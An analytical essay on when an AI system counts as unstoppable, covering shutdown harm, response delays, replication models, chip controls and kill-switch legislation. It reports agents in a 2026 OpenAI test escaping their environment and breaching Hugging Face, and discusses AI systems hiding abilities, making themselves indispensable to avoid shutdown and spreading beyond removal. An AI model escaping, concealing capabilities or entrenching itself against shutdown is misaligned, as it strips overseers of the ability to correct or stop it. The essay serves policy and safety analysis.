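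Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to act before the threat is proven. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures against serious and irreversible harm. This is a strong argument for inspections or licensing, which kill nobody, but a much weaker one for a grid shutdown, which would itself do serious and irreversible harm. Their argument also rests partly on the right to life, which the people who would die in the blackout also have.

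When it is uncertain whether a threat is real, an evaluator should therefore expect the limit on acceptable harm to be well below what expected deaths would justify. Better evidence may raise this limit. If a test could raise the probability that the threat is real from 5% to 90%, the chance that the shutdown would save anyone would rise from 1.5% to 27%, and a government might then be willing to order it.

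### Growing dependence on AI

The harm from shutting down AI depends partly on what else stops working as a result. As hospitals, food suppliers and banks come to rely on AI, shutting it down does more harm, so a fixed limit on acceptable harm rules out more plans for doing so.

A hospital can keep a generator for power cuts, but to cope without AI it needs staff who can still read scans, check doses and organise shifts, and it will lose that ability if it stops training them. A supermarket chain that leaves its ordering and deliveries to AI agents may have no staff who know the suppliers. Failures in finance would make both problems worse. In the Lloyd's scenario, electronic payments fail and there are too few working cash machines, so people cannot buy even what is in the shops.

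The earlier invented plan, in which a dozen governments close every large data centre, has a 70% chance of success and would kill 10,000 people through failed services. If the test allows up to one million deaths and requires at least a 50% chance of success, this plan makes the system stoppable. If dependence on AI doubled the plan's death toll every year, the plan would kill 1.28 million people after seven years. The system would then be unstoppable, although it had gained no new abilities and the governments could still close the data centres.

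A developer could exploit this by making its product indispensable. The product would then be harder to stop even though it was no more capable, and the developer would not have to defend it against anyone. An AI system acting to avoid shutdown could make itself indispensable in the same way, and its customers would probably welcome the service.

Dependence could grow more slowly. If hospitals and other essential services kept manual alternatives and practised using them, and this held the rise in the death toll to 20% a year, the plan would stay under the ceiling for 25 years. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy. Such resilience would limit the damage from accidents and, for the unstoppability test, keep plans available.

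The harm caused by stopping a dangerous system also depends on whether people rely on that system or on AI in general. If they can identify the machines the system is using, they can switch those off and leave other AI services running. If they can't, they may have to shut down everything, and the harm then includes the loss of every service that relies on AI. Better methods of locating a system can therefore reduce the harm of stopping it, even if people depend on AI as much as before.

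### Whether refusing to pay is inability

A natural objection to any ceiling based on acceptance is that people may be able to do something they refuse to do. If governments could shut down the grids but decide that 50 million deaths are too many, they have chosen not to act, perhaps rightly, and the AI has not defeated them. The objection succeeds if the test is read literally, so that only ability matters. It has less force against the survival ceiling, because a plan that would end humanity would fail to protect people however willing they were to carry it out.

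A supporter of the feasibility reading can reply that a plan nobody would carry out protects no one. This reply assumes we can correctly predict that people would refuse. The pandemic is a reason for caution about such predictions, because people accepted restrictions in March 2020 that few would have accepted in January. Someone who says that nobody would ever carry out a plan should specify what evidence of danger people would have when deciding, and whether they would still refuse if thousands had already died.

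An evaluator can avoid much of the dispute by reporting the harm done by the least harmful plan that has the required chance of stopping the system within the time window. In the three-plan example at the start of the schema, this is 10,000 deaths if a 50% chance of success is enough, and 50 million if the chance must be 90%. Readers can then apply their own limit. Those who think 50 million deaths are too many will still know that the system can be stopped with that much harm, and that finding a plan within their limit would change their verdict.

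## Setting the time window

A plan that does little harm and is likely to work can still come too late. To judge whether there is enough time, an evaluator has to distinguish the deadline, the response time and the horizon. The deadline is the last moment at which people could begin a plan that would still work. The response time is how long people take to notice the system, work out what it is, agree on a plan and carry it out. The horizon, T in the schema, is the longest delay that the evaluator chooses to allow for stopping the system.

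Suppose people can stop a system only if they start disconnecting it by day 40. Officials need 30 days to notice it and agree on a plan, and technicians then need 20 days to disconnect the machines, so the work starts on day 30 and ends on day 50. The system counts as stoppable if the time window is a year but unstoppable if it is a month, even though people do eventually stop it. If officials needed 45 days, the technicians would start too late, and the system would be unstoppable no matter how long the window was.

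The deadline and the response time are forecasts and can be wrong, but the evaluator chooses the horizon and so has to report it with the verdict.

### Systems that become unstoppable after release

On Critch and Krueger's timeline, a deployed technology first becomes transformative, then prepotent, then unsurvivable, although it may never reach the later stages and may reach several at once. When a system becomes prepotent, humanity has "no further ability to reverse or stop" its impact, so on the literal reading that moment is the deadline for acting. If a system is already prepotent when it goes into use, people had to act before its release, but if it becomes prepotent later, they also have the time between its release and that moment.

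That interval can end without warning. In one of the paper's examples, a group deploys a powerful system that manages the development of machine-learning software. The system lacks a key cognitive ability, so it isn't prepotent. Around the same time, another group publishes an algorithm that the system learns about and uses to gain the missing ability, so neither group could have predicted when the interval would end by studying only its own work.

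Developers might also miss the change because they get too little information about how their system interacts with the world, ignore that information, or cannot work out what it implies. The system might also conceal some of its abilities. If an evaluator tests a system at release and finds that people could stop it, the result shows only that the deadline had not yet passed.

The date of release can be unclear too. Critch and Krueger consider accidental releases, thefts, and running systems that arrange their own deployment against their developers' wishes. These cases have no official launch date, so it is safer to count from the first moment the system could act on the outside world.

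### Whether stopping it after fifty years counts

The clause requires that a "concurrently existing" collective stop the system. If this means people alive at deployment, the time window is at most about a century, and in practice much shorter. If it means people alive at the same time as the system or its continuing effects, each new generation gets its own chance to stop it. Critch and Krueger's phrase "no further ability" favours the second interpretation, because it applies to humanity from then on, with no end date.

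Even then, the phrase excludes a group whose members never live at the same time. Engineers who understood the system in 2030 and engineers with better tools in 2080 might have been able to stop it together, but they cannot form one collective. The later group would have only whatever notes and equipment the earlier one left.

A plan that takes fifty years also makes the assumption of unanimous agreement harder to justify. Many of the people who agreed at the start will have died, and their successors never took part in the agreement. An evaluator who uses the literal reading has to assume that these newcomers adopt the aim, which is doubtful on the feasibility reading. If a government faces an election every four years and the plan has a 95% chance of surviving each one, it has only a 54% chance of surviving twelve.

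How much the system changes before people halt it also matters. Suppose a self-expanding machine industry takes over 1% of the world's land each year. If people halt it after fifty years, they save half the land. At 2% a year, the industry would have taken all the land by then, and people would have to reverse the change instead.

Someone studying extinction risk has good reason to count a late success in stopping the system, because it would still save humanity. An official deciding whether to license a system should probably use a horizon of months or a few years, since stopping it after fifty years would do little to protect citizens. A very long horizon also makes the test hard to apply. The evaluator would have to predict what engineers could do half a century from now, and could declare almost any system stoppable by assuming enough progress.

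### The stages of a response

A response has five stages: detecting that something is wrong, attributing it to a particular system, deciding what to do, carrying out the decision, and confirming that nothing remains. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) describes weaknesses at several of these stages. It defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results.

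Detection currently depends on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, with limited checking by outsiders. A model may behave differently in a test than in use, and people can run and modify an open-source model without anyone monitoring it. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that detection will happen within a fixed number of days.

Attribution matters because the right response can depend on who or what is responsible, as it did for the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. People can also use it to decide which machines to look at.

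The decision may be slow even when the evidence is good. Somani and colleagues find no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without one, staff have to argue about each alarm as it arrives. The report recommends that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly, which is easier than most ways of saving time in an emergency.

Delay at one stage can lengthen the next. According to Somani and colleagues, containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. The time needed to disconnect a system and a plan's chance of success therefore both depend on the system's state when people find it.

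People can sometimes overlap the stages, for example by isolating suspect servers before they know who is responsible. Confirmation comes last and can continue after the deadline if the earlier stages were finished in time. Until it is complete, people cannot know that they have succeeded, and they may have to keep disruptive restrictions in place.

Typical durations can make a response look more reliable than it is. Suppose the first four stages usually take three days each, or twelve days in total, but each has a 10% chance of taking a month. If the deadline is in three weeks and the delays are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 66%. The system is therefore stoppable with a success bar of 50% but not 90%.

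### Delays in the July 2026 incident

The incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems gives some real durations.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the June alert |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Earliest known suspicious activity by the agents involving Hugging Face | −45 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI, and staff decide that the test can continue | 0 |
| About 9 July | Agents start trying to leave the test environment | 12 |
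| 11–13 July | Agents gain access to Hugging Face's servers | 14–16 |
| 19 July | Agents gain access to some of OpenAI's own internal systems | 22 |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses the incident | 24 |
| 28 July | OpenAI says that the agents also got into accounts on four other services | 31 |

The June and 19 July dates come from OpenAI's technical report, as described in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). An internal team had also noticed warning signs about a month before the alert. OpenAI thus had its first evidence weeks before the breach, and the delay at that point was mainly in deciding whether to respond. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals “could have triggered an earlier response”. That is easier to see in hindsight, and stopping a test after every alert might have meant stopping many harmless tests.

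OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own agent was responsible for the hack. The News International's *How did OpenAI miss its own agent going rogue?* (2026), citing Reuters, puts the delay at more than a week, and Stimson (2026), in *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, gives a similar figure. Perez's count of four days starts when Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, which probably explains most of the difference. The agents were still active inside OpenAI on 19 July, so stopping the intrusion at Hugging Face had not stopped them everywhere.

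Confirmation took longest. The four additional services described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026) came to light a week after the first disclosure. In September, an independent researcher found activity from 13 May that, according to researchers who reviewed it, went beyond what OpenAI had disclosed. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that neither these researchers nor OpenAI found evidence linking it to the July breach. In another case, OpenAI employees reportedly learned that their AI was responsible for activity involving the software repository RubyGems only after an outside group found it. Outsiders were therefore still adding to the record more than seven weeks after the first disclosure.

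One incident cannot show how long a response usually takes. OpenAI was investigating its own agents on its own systems, which should have made attribution easier than it would be for a stolen or hidden model. But its staff did not know they were in an emergency, and they would probably be quicker to stop a test next time.

### How much harder each day of delay makes it

Delay matters most when a system is spreading. Suppose a system starts with 100 copies and the number doubles every two days. After *t* days there are

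N(t) = 100 × 2<sup>t/2</sup>

copies. The number grows continuously at a rate of (ln 2)/2, or about 0.347, per copy per day. To make it fall, people have to remove more than 0.347 × N copies a day.

| Response starts | Copies by then | Removals needed per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 100 | more than 35 |
| Day 7 | 1,131 | more than 392 |
| Day 14 | 12,800 | more than 4,436 |
| Day 21 | 144,815 | more than 50,189 |

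A week's delay makes the task about eleven times as large. A small shortfall in the removal rate can also decide whether a team succeeds. A team that starts on day 14 and removes 5,000 copies a day clears all of them in just over six days, while one that removes 4,000 a day falls behind and faces about 52,000 copies after ten days.

The model also shows how a deadline depends on the people responding. A team that can remove 1,000 copies a day has to start before about day 9.7. Doubling the team gives it only two more days, and making it ten times as large gives it less than a week, so detecting the system a week earlier helps more than a tenfold increase in staff.

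These results rest on the strong assumptions that every copy reproduces at the same steady rate, machines never run out, and people remove the same number of copies each day however many there are. They also assume that removed copies stay removed and that the rest do not fight back or learn to hide. In reality, the first few thousand copies might be easy to find and the last few very hard.

If people had a tool that removed a fixed share of the copies each day, the start date would matter much less. The number of copies grows by about 41% a day, so the tool would have to remove more than 29% of them daily to reduce the total. A tool that removed 40% a day would reduce 1,131 copies to fewer than one in about 43 days, and 12,800 copies in about 58. The week's delay would add about fifteen days, but people would still succeed. A tool that removed 25% a day would fail no matter when they started.

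Limited hardware also helps the people responding. Suppose only 10,000 machines in the world can run the system, and that its growth slows in proportion to the share of them already in use. Growth then peaks at about 866 copies a day, when half the machines are occupied. If people started responding on day 14, they would face about 5,639 copies, and removing more than 866 a day would be enough to eliminate them. If they started on day 7, they would need to remove about 319 a day. With a million suitable machines, the limit would make little difference in the first two weeks, and people starting on day 14 would still need to remove about 4,300 copies a day.

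However, a limit on the number of copies does not limit the harm they can do. If 5,000 copies are enough to take over a power grid, a limit of 10,000 would not prevent it.

The model also gives a minimum time for confirming that every copy is gone. Suppose people can detect the system only when it has at least 100 copies. If they miss one copy, it grows back to 100 in about 13 days, so they would have to wait almost two weeks after the last known removal before the absence of new signs was much evidence that they had succeeded. If a copy can lie dormant, no waiting period is long enough, and people would need another way to check the machines.

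### Choosing when the clock starts

The same response can succeed or fail depending on the date from which an evaluator counts. Suppose copies double every two days, as before, and people can remove 1,000 a day. The first warning comes on day 5, and the public recognises the danger on day 12. People need four days before they can start removing copies, whichever event prompts them.

| Clock starts at | Removal begins | Removals needed per day | Verdict |
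|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Day 4 | 139 | Stoppable |
| First warning | Day 9 | 784 | Stoppable |
| Public recognition | Day 16 | 8,872 | Unstoppable |

Critch and Krueger's definition concerns what people could do if a system "is deployed", so the most natural literal reading starts the window at deployment. On this reading, the evaluator can leave out the time needed to detect the transformation and decide to act, because people who suddenly agree that it should stop must also know that it is happening. They may still need time to locate the copies and find a plan that works. The result shows whether a fully alert humanity could stop the system, so it is useful as an upper limit but poorly predicts what would happen.

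Starting the window at the first warning is better for testing emergency institutions, although people often disagree afterwards about which warning was first. For the July incident, it could be the activity on 13 May, the signs that OpenAI's staff noticed in late May or the alert on 27 June. OpenAI had two weeks to prevent the breach of Hugging Face if the window starts at the alert, and more than eight if it starts on 13 May, but the earlier date is only fair if someone could have recognised that activity for what it was. To avoid choosing with hindsight, an evaluator should describe in advance what kind of evidence would start the window.

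The time window should start at public recognition for a plan that needs wide support, such as a national shutdown of data centres, but that is too late for a plan that a developer can carry out alone. By the time OpenAI told the public about the July incident, the breach of Hugging Face had happened.

Critch and Krueger quote a warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that also applies to slower machines. A factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible could bankrupt its owner, who learns only from the unsold stock that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have switched off the machines at any time in those six months. A time window that starts when the owner notices the problem would start six months after production should have stopped.

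### When no single day is the last chance

Losing control could also take decades, as machines take over people's work and people forget how to do it. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how this could happen without a sudden jump in AI capability or a deliberate seizure of power. At first, people lose influence relative to machines but may still grow richer through investments or government payments. Later, they may be unable to afford land, energy or food, because machines can use the same resources more profitably.

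In such a world, ordinary measures of prosperity give little warning. The paper proposes tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Workers' share of US output has been about 60% for over a century, so a lasting fall would be noticeable. Critch and Krueger similarly suggest monitoring literacy, numeracy, attention span and other human abilities. These measures could show that people are becoming weaker, but not how much weakness would be too much.

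People would also become less able to resist. Strikes matter less when machines do the work, and a government with automated police and soldiers has less reason to fear that its forces will refuse an order. This matters most on the feasibility reading, where some people have to overcome the opposition of others. On the literal reading, the owners and officials have joined the agreement too, so nobody needs to strike or protest. Humanity would lose the ability to stop the process only when the owners lose control of the machines, or when people can no longer run a society without them. That could happen many years after effective political resistance becomes impossible.

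The response also takes longer as people depend more on AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people may stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, so skills could disappear even before machines can do those jobs. Suppose people would need ten years to rebuild an economy they could run themselves, and each further year of dependence adds six months. If the horizon allows fifteen years for the response, the process is stoppable as long as they start within the next ten years, and a horizon of twenty years extends that deadline to twenty. The growing harm from a shutdown could rule out the plan sooner.

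Even with a fixed horizon, the deadline for stopping a process may depend largely on the chance of success required to call it stoppable. Suppose the chance of reversing the process is 95% today and falls by three percentage points a year. With a threshold of 80%, the process becomes unstoppable after five years, and with one of 50%, after fifteen, though nothing special happens in either year. When control is lost quickly, a delay of hours can turn near-certain success into near-certain failure, so the exact threshold hardly affects the date. For slow loss of control, an evaluator should give the chance of success at several dates instead of a single deadline.

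Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe only the feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out organised resistance, the conflicts that would follow and the possibility of a trend reversing. Jedlička also expects people to react to what they think AI will do, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. Serious disruption could therefore come before the technology that people fear.

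This is a good reason not to extend today's trends in a straight line. Claims Journal reports that several leading US AI executives called for a slowdown after the July incident, which is some early evidence of such a reaction. But they were responding to a sudden and widely publicised event, and a slow loss of influence may never produce one. Even if opposition is likely, it may fail or come after people have lost the means to act on it.

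Jedlička's argument mostly concerns whether people would try to stop the change, so it affects the feasibility reading much more than the literal one. The conflict he expects could move the deadline on either reading. Early opposition might postpone it by preserving human skills and institutions, but a war over AI could bring it forward by destroying the resources people need to control AI.

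## Dating the verdict as institutions and defences change

Two identical AI systems can get different verdicts if people are better prepared for one than for the other. The threshold of capability above which people can no longer stop a system depends on the world (W in the schema) as well as on the machine. It changes when governments build or neglect defences, so a verdict on unstoppability needs a date.

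### Why capability alone cannot settle it

The danger of an infectious disease depends on its hosts in the same way. A person with measles would infect roughly 15 others if nobody were immune. If 90% of people are immune, each case infects 1.5 others and the outbreak grows, but if 95% are immune, each case infects 0.75 others and the outbreak dies out. Someone who studied only the virus could not predict which would happen.

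The argument for AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system is unstoppable for a group if the group has no plan that would stop it within the chosen limits on harm, time and risk of failure.
2. Whether such a plan exists depends partly on what people can detect, reach and switch off.
3. Those abilities can change while the system stays the same.
4. A system can therefore become unstoppable, or cease to be, without any change in the system itself.

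A critic would probably attack the second premise, since the first restates the schema and the third is hard to deny. The critic might say that a sufficiently intelligent system would defeat any defence people could build. If so, preparation makes no difference above some level of capability. But that only limits how far the threshold can rise, and nobody knows where the limit is, so anyone who thinks a particular system lies above it has to show why.

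Unstoppability is an extrinsic disposition, because it is a power to withstand whatever a particular group of people can do. A disposition is a tendency or power, such as fragility, and it is extrinsic if perfect duplicates can differ in it. Jennifer McKitrick's *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003) argues that such dispositions exist, although many philosophers had assumed that all dispositions were intrinsic. For example, a key can lose the power to open a certain front door when a locksmith changes the lock, even though the key itself stays the same. McKitrick's other examples include vulnerability, visibility and weight.

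She considers the objection that an intrinsic property fully explains the power. The key keeps its power to open locks of a certain shape, whatever happens to the door. Similarly, an AI system could have an intrinsic power to defeat one exactly specified set of defences, and it would keep that power even after people replaced those defences. That is true, but an official can't tell from it whether the system can defeat the country's current defences, just as a householder can't tell from a key's shape alone whether it still opens the door.

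In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom also relates a technology's danger to the condition of the world it appears in. He proposes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited capacity to prevent crimes before they happen, the world has limited capacity to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives are so diverse that some would cause destruction on purpose. Bostrom imagines physicists discovering an easy way to make nuclear weapons from common materials. That discovery would devastate a world in the default condition, but perhaps not one that had left it.

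Bostrom's hypothesis is about whether devastation would happen, while the unstoppability clause is about whether people could prevent or undo a transformation. On the literal reading, the clause assumes away hostile motives and most failures of global coordination, but people may still be unable to find what they want to stop. On the feasibility reading, all three of Bostrom's conditions matter.

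### What sudden agreement cannot supply

The literal reading already assumes agreement, so better diplomacy alone doesn't change the verdict. Equipment and skills do matter, because "suddenly" agreeing on an aim doesn't give people a list of where the world's AI chips are, hardware that can switch those chips off, or teams who have practised using it. If people have to build these things after they agree, that uses up part of the time window.

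The value of having an institution or defence ready depends on how long it takes to build and how soon people need it. If people must act within 60 days and a chip register takes two years to compile, only an existing register will help. If the transformation would take fifty years, a united humanity could still compile one from scratch.

Agreement would also make some of what these tools do unnecessary. Governments want chip registers largely because owners might hide their chips. On the literal reading, no member of the collective hides anything, so people could ask every owner to report. They would still need records to find chips that their owners had lost track of, or that the AI system had rented through a front company. An evaluator should therefore give a register less credit on the literal reading than on the feasibility reading. A treaty gets credit on the literal reading only for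 what it has already produced, such as trained inspectors.

On the feasibility reading, agreement and equipment both matter, and either can be nearly useless without the other. Suppose the best plan against a system has a 40% chance of working if everyone agrees, and an 80% chance if people have also built the right equipment. Present institutions have a 20% chance of agreeing in time, and a treaty would raise that to 70%.

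| Preparation | Literal reading | Feasibility reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 8% |
| Treaty only | 40% | 28% |
| Equipment only | 80% | 16% |
| Treaty and equipment | 80% | 56% |

If the threshold for success is 50%, equipment alone makes the system stoppable on the literal reading. On the feasibility reading, the system is stoppable only with both the equipment and institutional change. A government that spent its whole budget on equipment could therefore change the verdict on the literal reading without making its citizens much safer.

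### What each measure changes

Most proposals either improve the group's coordination (K) or help more plans meet the limits by reducing their harm (B), shortening the time they take (T) or raising their chance of success (p).

| Measure | Main effect in the schema | Does it matter on the literal reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and inspections | Plans are faster and more likely to work | Yes, apart from catching cheats |
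| Chips that need regular permission to run | Plans are faster and more likely to work | Yes |
| Trained response teams | Plans are faster and more likely to work | Yes |
| Legal power to order a shutdown | Better coordination | No |
| Treaty among host states | Better coordination | Only through the staff and equipment it has produced |
| Hospitals and utilities that can work without AI | Plans do less harm | Yes, if there is a cost ceiling or the response depends on them |
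| Defensive AI | Plans are more likely to work | Yes, if people can control it |

Barnett and colleagues distinguish three capacities that authorities might need: restricting training, restricting changes made after training, and restricting inference (running a trained model). Once developers have trained a dangerous system, controls on training matter less and controls on inference matter more. For the unstoppability test, controls on inference therefore mainly affect whether authorities can stop the running system, while the other two affect whether it can improve and whether someone can build another.

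Some of these controls would be much easier to introduce than others. Barnett and colleagues rate technological readiness highest for tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors, and for shutting down chip factories in a way that rival states can verify. They rate it lowest for chips that report their own location or enforce rules about their use. An assessor who assumes a government can rely on such chips is probably describing a future world. Barnett and colleagues also warn that chips will become harder to track the longer governments wait, because a register has to cover those already shipped.

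The most ambitious proposal is a global "Off Switch", which Barnett and Scher (2025) define in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to halt frontier AI on demand. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour an eventual halt because they think the present course is likely to end in human extinction. But they say that even people who see no need for a halt should want humanity to be able to carry one out. Malo Bourgon, who leads the institute, likewise told Canadian members of parliament that building an off switch would not mean shutting down all AI development (openparliament.ca). He also said that the world was "not there yet" and lacked the political will.

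The legal and institutional parts of an Off Switch would mainly improve coordination, so they would matter most on the feasibility reading, while the technical parts would matter on both readings. The proposal relies heavily on controlling specialised chips, so it could keep companies from training a more dangerous system and could stop a system that runs only on monitored chips, but it would do much less about one that had spread to ordinary computers.

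#### Chips that stop without permission

Under one proposal, an AI chip would need a digital licence that a regulator renews periodically. If the licence expired, the chip would stop working or run more slowly. The technology news site Slashdot described the idea in 2024, along with its proposers' warning that criminals might attack the mechanism if designers implemented it badly.

Chips normally run until someone stops them, but such a chip stops unless someone acts to keep it running. An AI system therefore could not avoid shutdown by cutting the connection through which a shutdown order would arrive. But the chip would keep running if the regulator noticed nothing wrong and kept renewing the licence.

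A shorter licence saves time in an emergency but increases the harm from a mistake. Suppose licences last 30 days and their expiry dates are evenly spread. If the regulator stops renewing them, half the chips are still running after 15 days, and the last one stops after 30. With seven-day licences, every chip stops within a week, but a week-long breakdown at the regulator would also stop every chip in the world, including those that hospitals use.

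The proposal would also leave out existing chips. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years. If every chip sold from now on needed permission and the old ones kept working, nine-tenths of all computing power would be under control after two years, but the other tenth would equal today's entire stock. Any system that can run on existing chips could still run without permission, so the measure would raise the threshold mostly for systems that need far more computing power than those chips provide.

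#### Stronger infrastructure and defensive AI

Stronger infrastructure can limit the harm from a shutdown and also keep a hostile system from getting what it needs. For example, power stations are harder to take over if their controls can't be reached over the internet. This helps people stop the system even on the literal reading of unstoppability, which sets no limit on how much harm stopping it may cause.

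Defensive AI is more controversial. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about "defensive acceleration", or investing heavily in defensive technologies, because biological weapons and some other technologies look much easier to use for attack than to defend against. This is a serious problem if the transformation works through a pathogen. It is less clearly a problem for software, because defenders who find a flaw can often repair it on millions of machines. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, gives the example of a flaw that someone found in October 2026, using OpenAI's tools, in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Attackers can use similar tools, so the advantage goes to whichever side finds the flaw first, and defenders still have to install the repair.

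Access to defensive AI also depends on where people live. Smith points out that Britain has no domestic developer of general-purpose models and relies on American and Chinese ones. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. An assessor whose collective is a single state should count only the defensive models that state could use in an emergency.

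### What the United States and Britain have done

The US government has shown that it can take a model away from users around the world. Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone within days of the export-control order of June 2026. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, as summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), argues that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it.

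Two members of Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, have proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. It would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop running a model, cut off its users and shut it down. It would cover models trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such a model and offer it to others.

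After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take measures up to a full shutdown. Such incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. They also include interference with a shutdown instruction, a model hiding its abilities from a monitor, and loss of control, so officials would not always have to wait for deaths. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to court, but its request would not suspend the order.

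The fine for disobeying an order could reach $20 million a day. That is about fifteen times the daily revenue of a company that takes in $500 million a year, but about 15% of the daily revenue of one that takes in $50 billion. The larger company might pay the fine for a while if it thought the order was mistaken.

In the schema, the bill would improve both the developer's technical ability to shut down its own model and the US government's ability to make the developer do so. On the literal reading, only the first matters. Several dangerous cases fall outside the bill. Its duties would not apply to a powerful model that a company uses only internally, because the company does not offer that model to others. The required off switch would not reach copies that thieves or users had already taken elsewhere. A company would also have 15 days to report an incident, and in that time copies that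 double every two days would multiply about 180 times.

It is also unclear whether the bill would cover one of the incidents that prompted it. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cites the July attack on Hugging Face as a danger that the bill addresses. But the agents that carried out the attack were taking part in an internal OpenAI test, and the bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could argue that the agents had left the test once they reached the open internet. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

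The US House of Representatives record lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. Introduction gives it no legal force. Three months later, in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) still described kill switches as something lawmakers "want", and found it unclear who would trigger them, what they would shut off and when. An assessor should not yet treat the bill's powers as existing.

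The British government rejected a similar power. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel had proposed it during the passage of a cyber security bill. *Alex Sobel's amendment* would have let regulations give a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, in an emergency. On 11 September 2026, the Cabinet Office replied that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Nina Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*).

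According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC, the government argued that blocking dangerous models in Britain would achieve little if they remained available or were built elsewhere. This is a good reason to doubt that Britain could stop a widely available technology alone, but a weaker argument against Sobel's amendment, which would also have applied to a dangerous system running in a British data centre. A plan that requires several host states to act also needs each of them to be able to act on its own territory, even though none could succeed alone.

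Three days before the refusal, Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government had already refused to support a ban on superintelligence but was open to narrower measures. The government has since taken other steps. On 12 October the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, announced a specialist capability for responding to major incidents involving AI agents and said the government would use frontier AI to strengthen its cyber defences. A government amendment followed on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as learning how AI security incidents occur and preventing them from recurring. Smith describes the government's new clause more broadly. She says it would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of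 their models and penalise those that refuse, and she objects that Parliament would have very little time to examine it.

Refusing the legal power made no difference on the literal reading, but a trained response team could make one if it exists and has the right equipment. The refusal can matter on the feasibility reading, because a team that finds a dangerous system in a data centre may still have to persuade the owner to switch it off.

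### How the threshold can fall while AI stands still

Defences need upkeep because staff leave, equipment goes out of date and governments cut the budgets of agencies that have had nothing to do for years. Meanwhile, the number of places where a given system could run tends to grow, because computers get cheaper and more powerful.

Suppose a system can run at 50,000 sites worldwide, and this number grows by 40% a year. An international team has 1,000 inspectors, each of whom can check 100 sites within the time window. Each year 15% of the inspectors leave, and nobody replaces them.

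| Year | Sites where the system could run | Sites the team can check | All sites checked in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 100,000 | Yes |
| 1 | 70,000 | 85,000 | Yes |
| 2 | 98,000 | 72,250 | No |

If stopping the system requires a check of every site, it becomes unstoppable during the second year, even though its code is the same. Keeping the team at full strength would help only until the third year, when there would be about 137,000 sites. After that, the team would have to grow as fast as the hardware spreads, or check each site faster.

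The ability to stop an AI system can fall suddenly and be hard to restore. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and governments cannot later recover every copy. Barnett and colleagues therefore treat security for model weights and limits on open release as essential to most plans for a halt. They also note that advanced chips now come from only dozens of factories. If many more countries learned to make such chips, governments would have more places to monitor.

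These changes would lower the threshold on both readings. On the feasibility reading, the threshold can also fall because a treaty lapses or two governments stop trusting each other, even if every inspector and switch is still in place.

### Objections to a threshold that moves

A forecaster may object that a moving threshold is useless for timelines. If the date when AI becomes unstoppable depends on future budgets and treaties, predicting that date requires predicting politics as well as technology.

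A forecast of when AI will become unstoppable depends on politics even if the forecaster leaves politics out. Suppose the most capable AI scores 50 on an invented index and gains 10 points a year, and the threshold for unstoppability is 80. If the threshold stays there, AI reaches it in three years. If better defences raise the threshold by four points a year, AI takes five years. If neglect lowers it by five points a year, AI takes only two. A forecaster who says "three years" is therefore assuming that governance will not change. Giving all three dates, with the assumption behind each, is more honest and lets a government see how much its decisions could change the date.

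The forecast may affect the outcome, which is the hardest part of the objection to answer. A widely believed warning that AI will become unstoppable in two years might lead governments to build defences that prove it wrong. That would be a good result, but it would make the forecaster's record hard to judge. A conditional forecast reduces this problem because it can still be correct if people change course.

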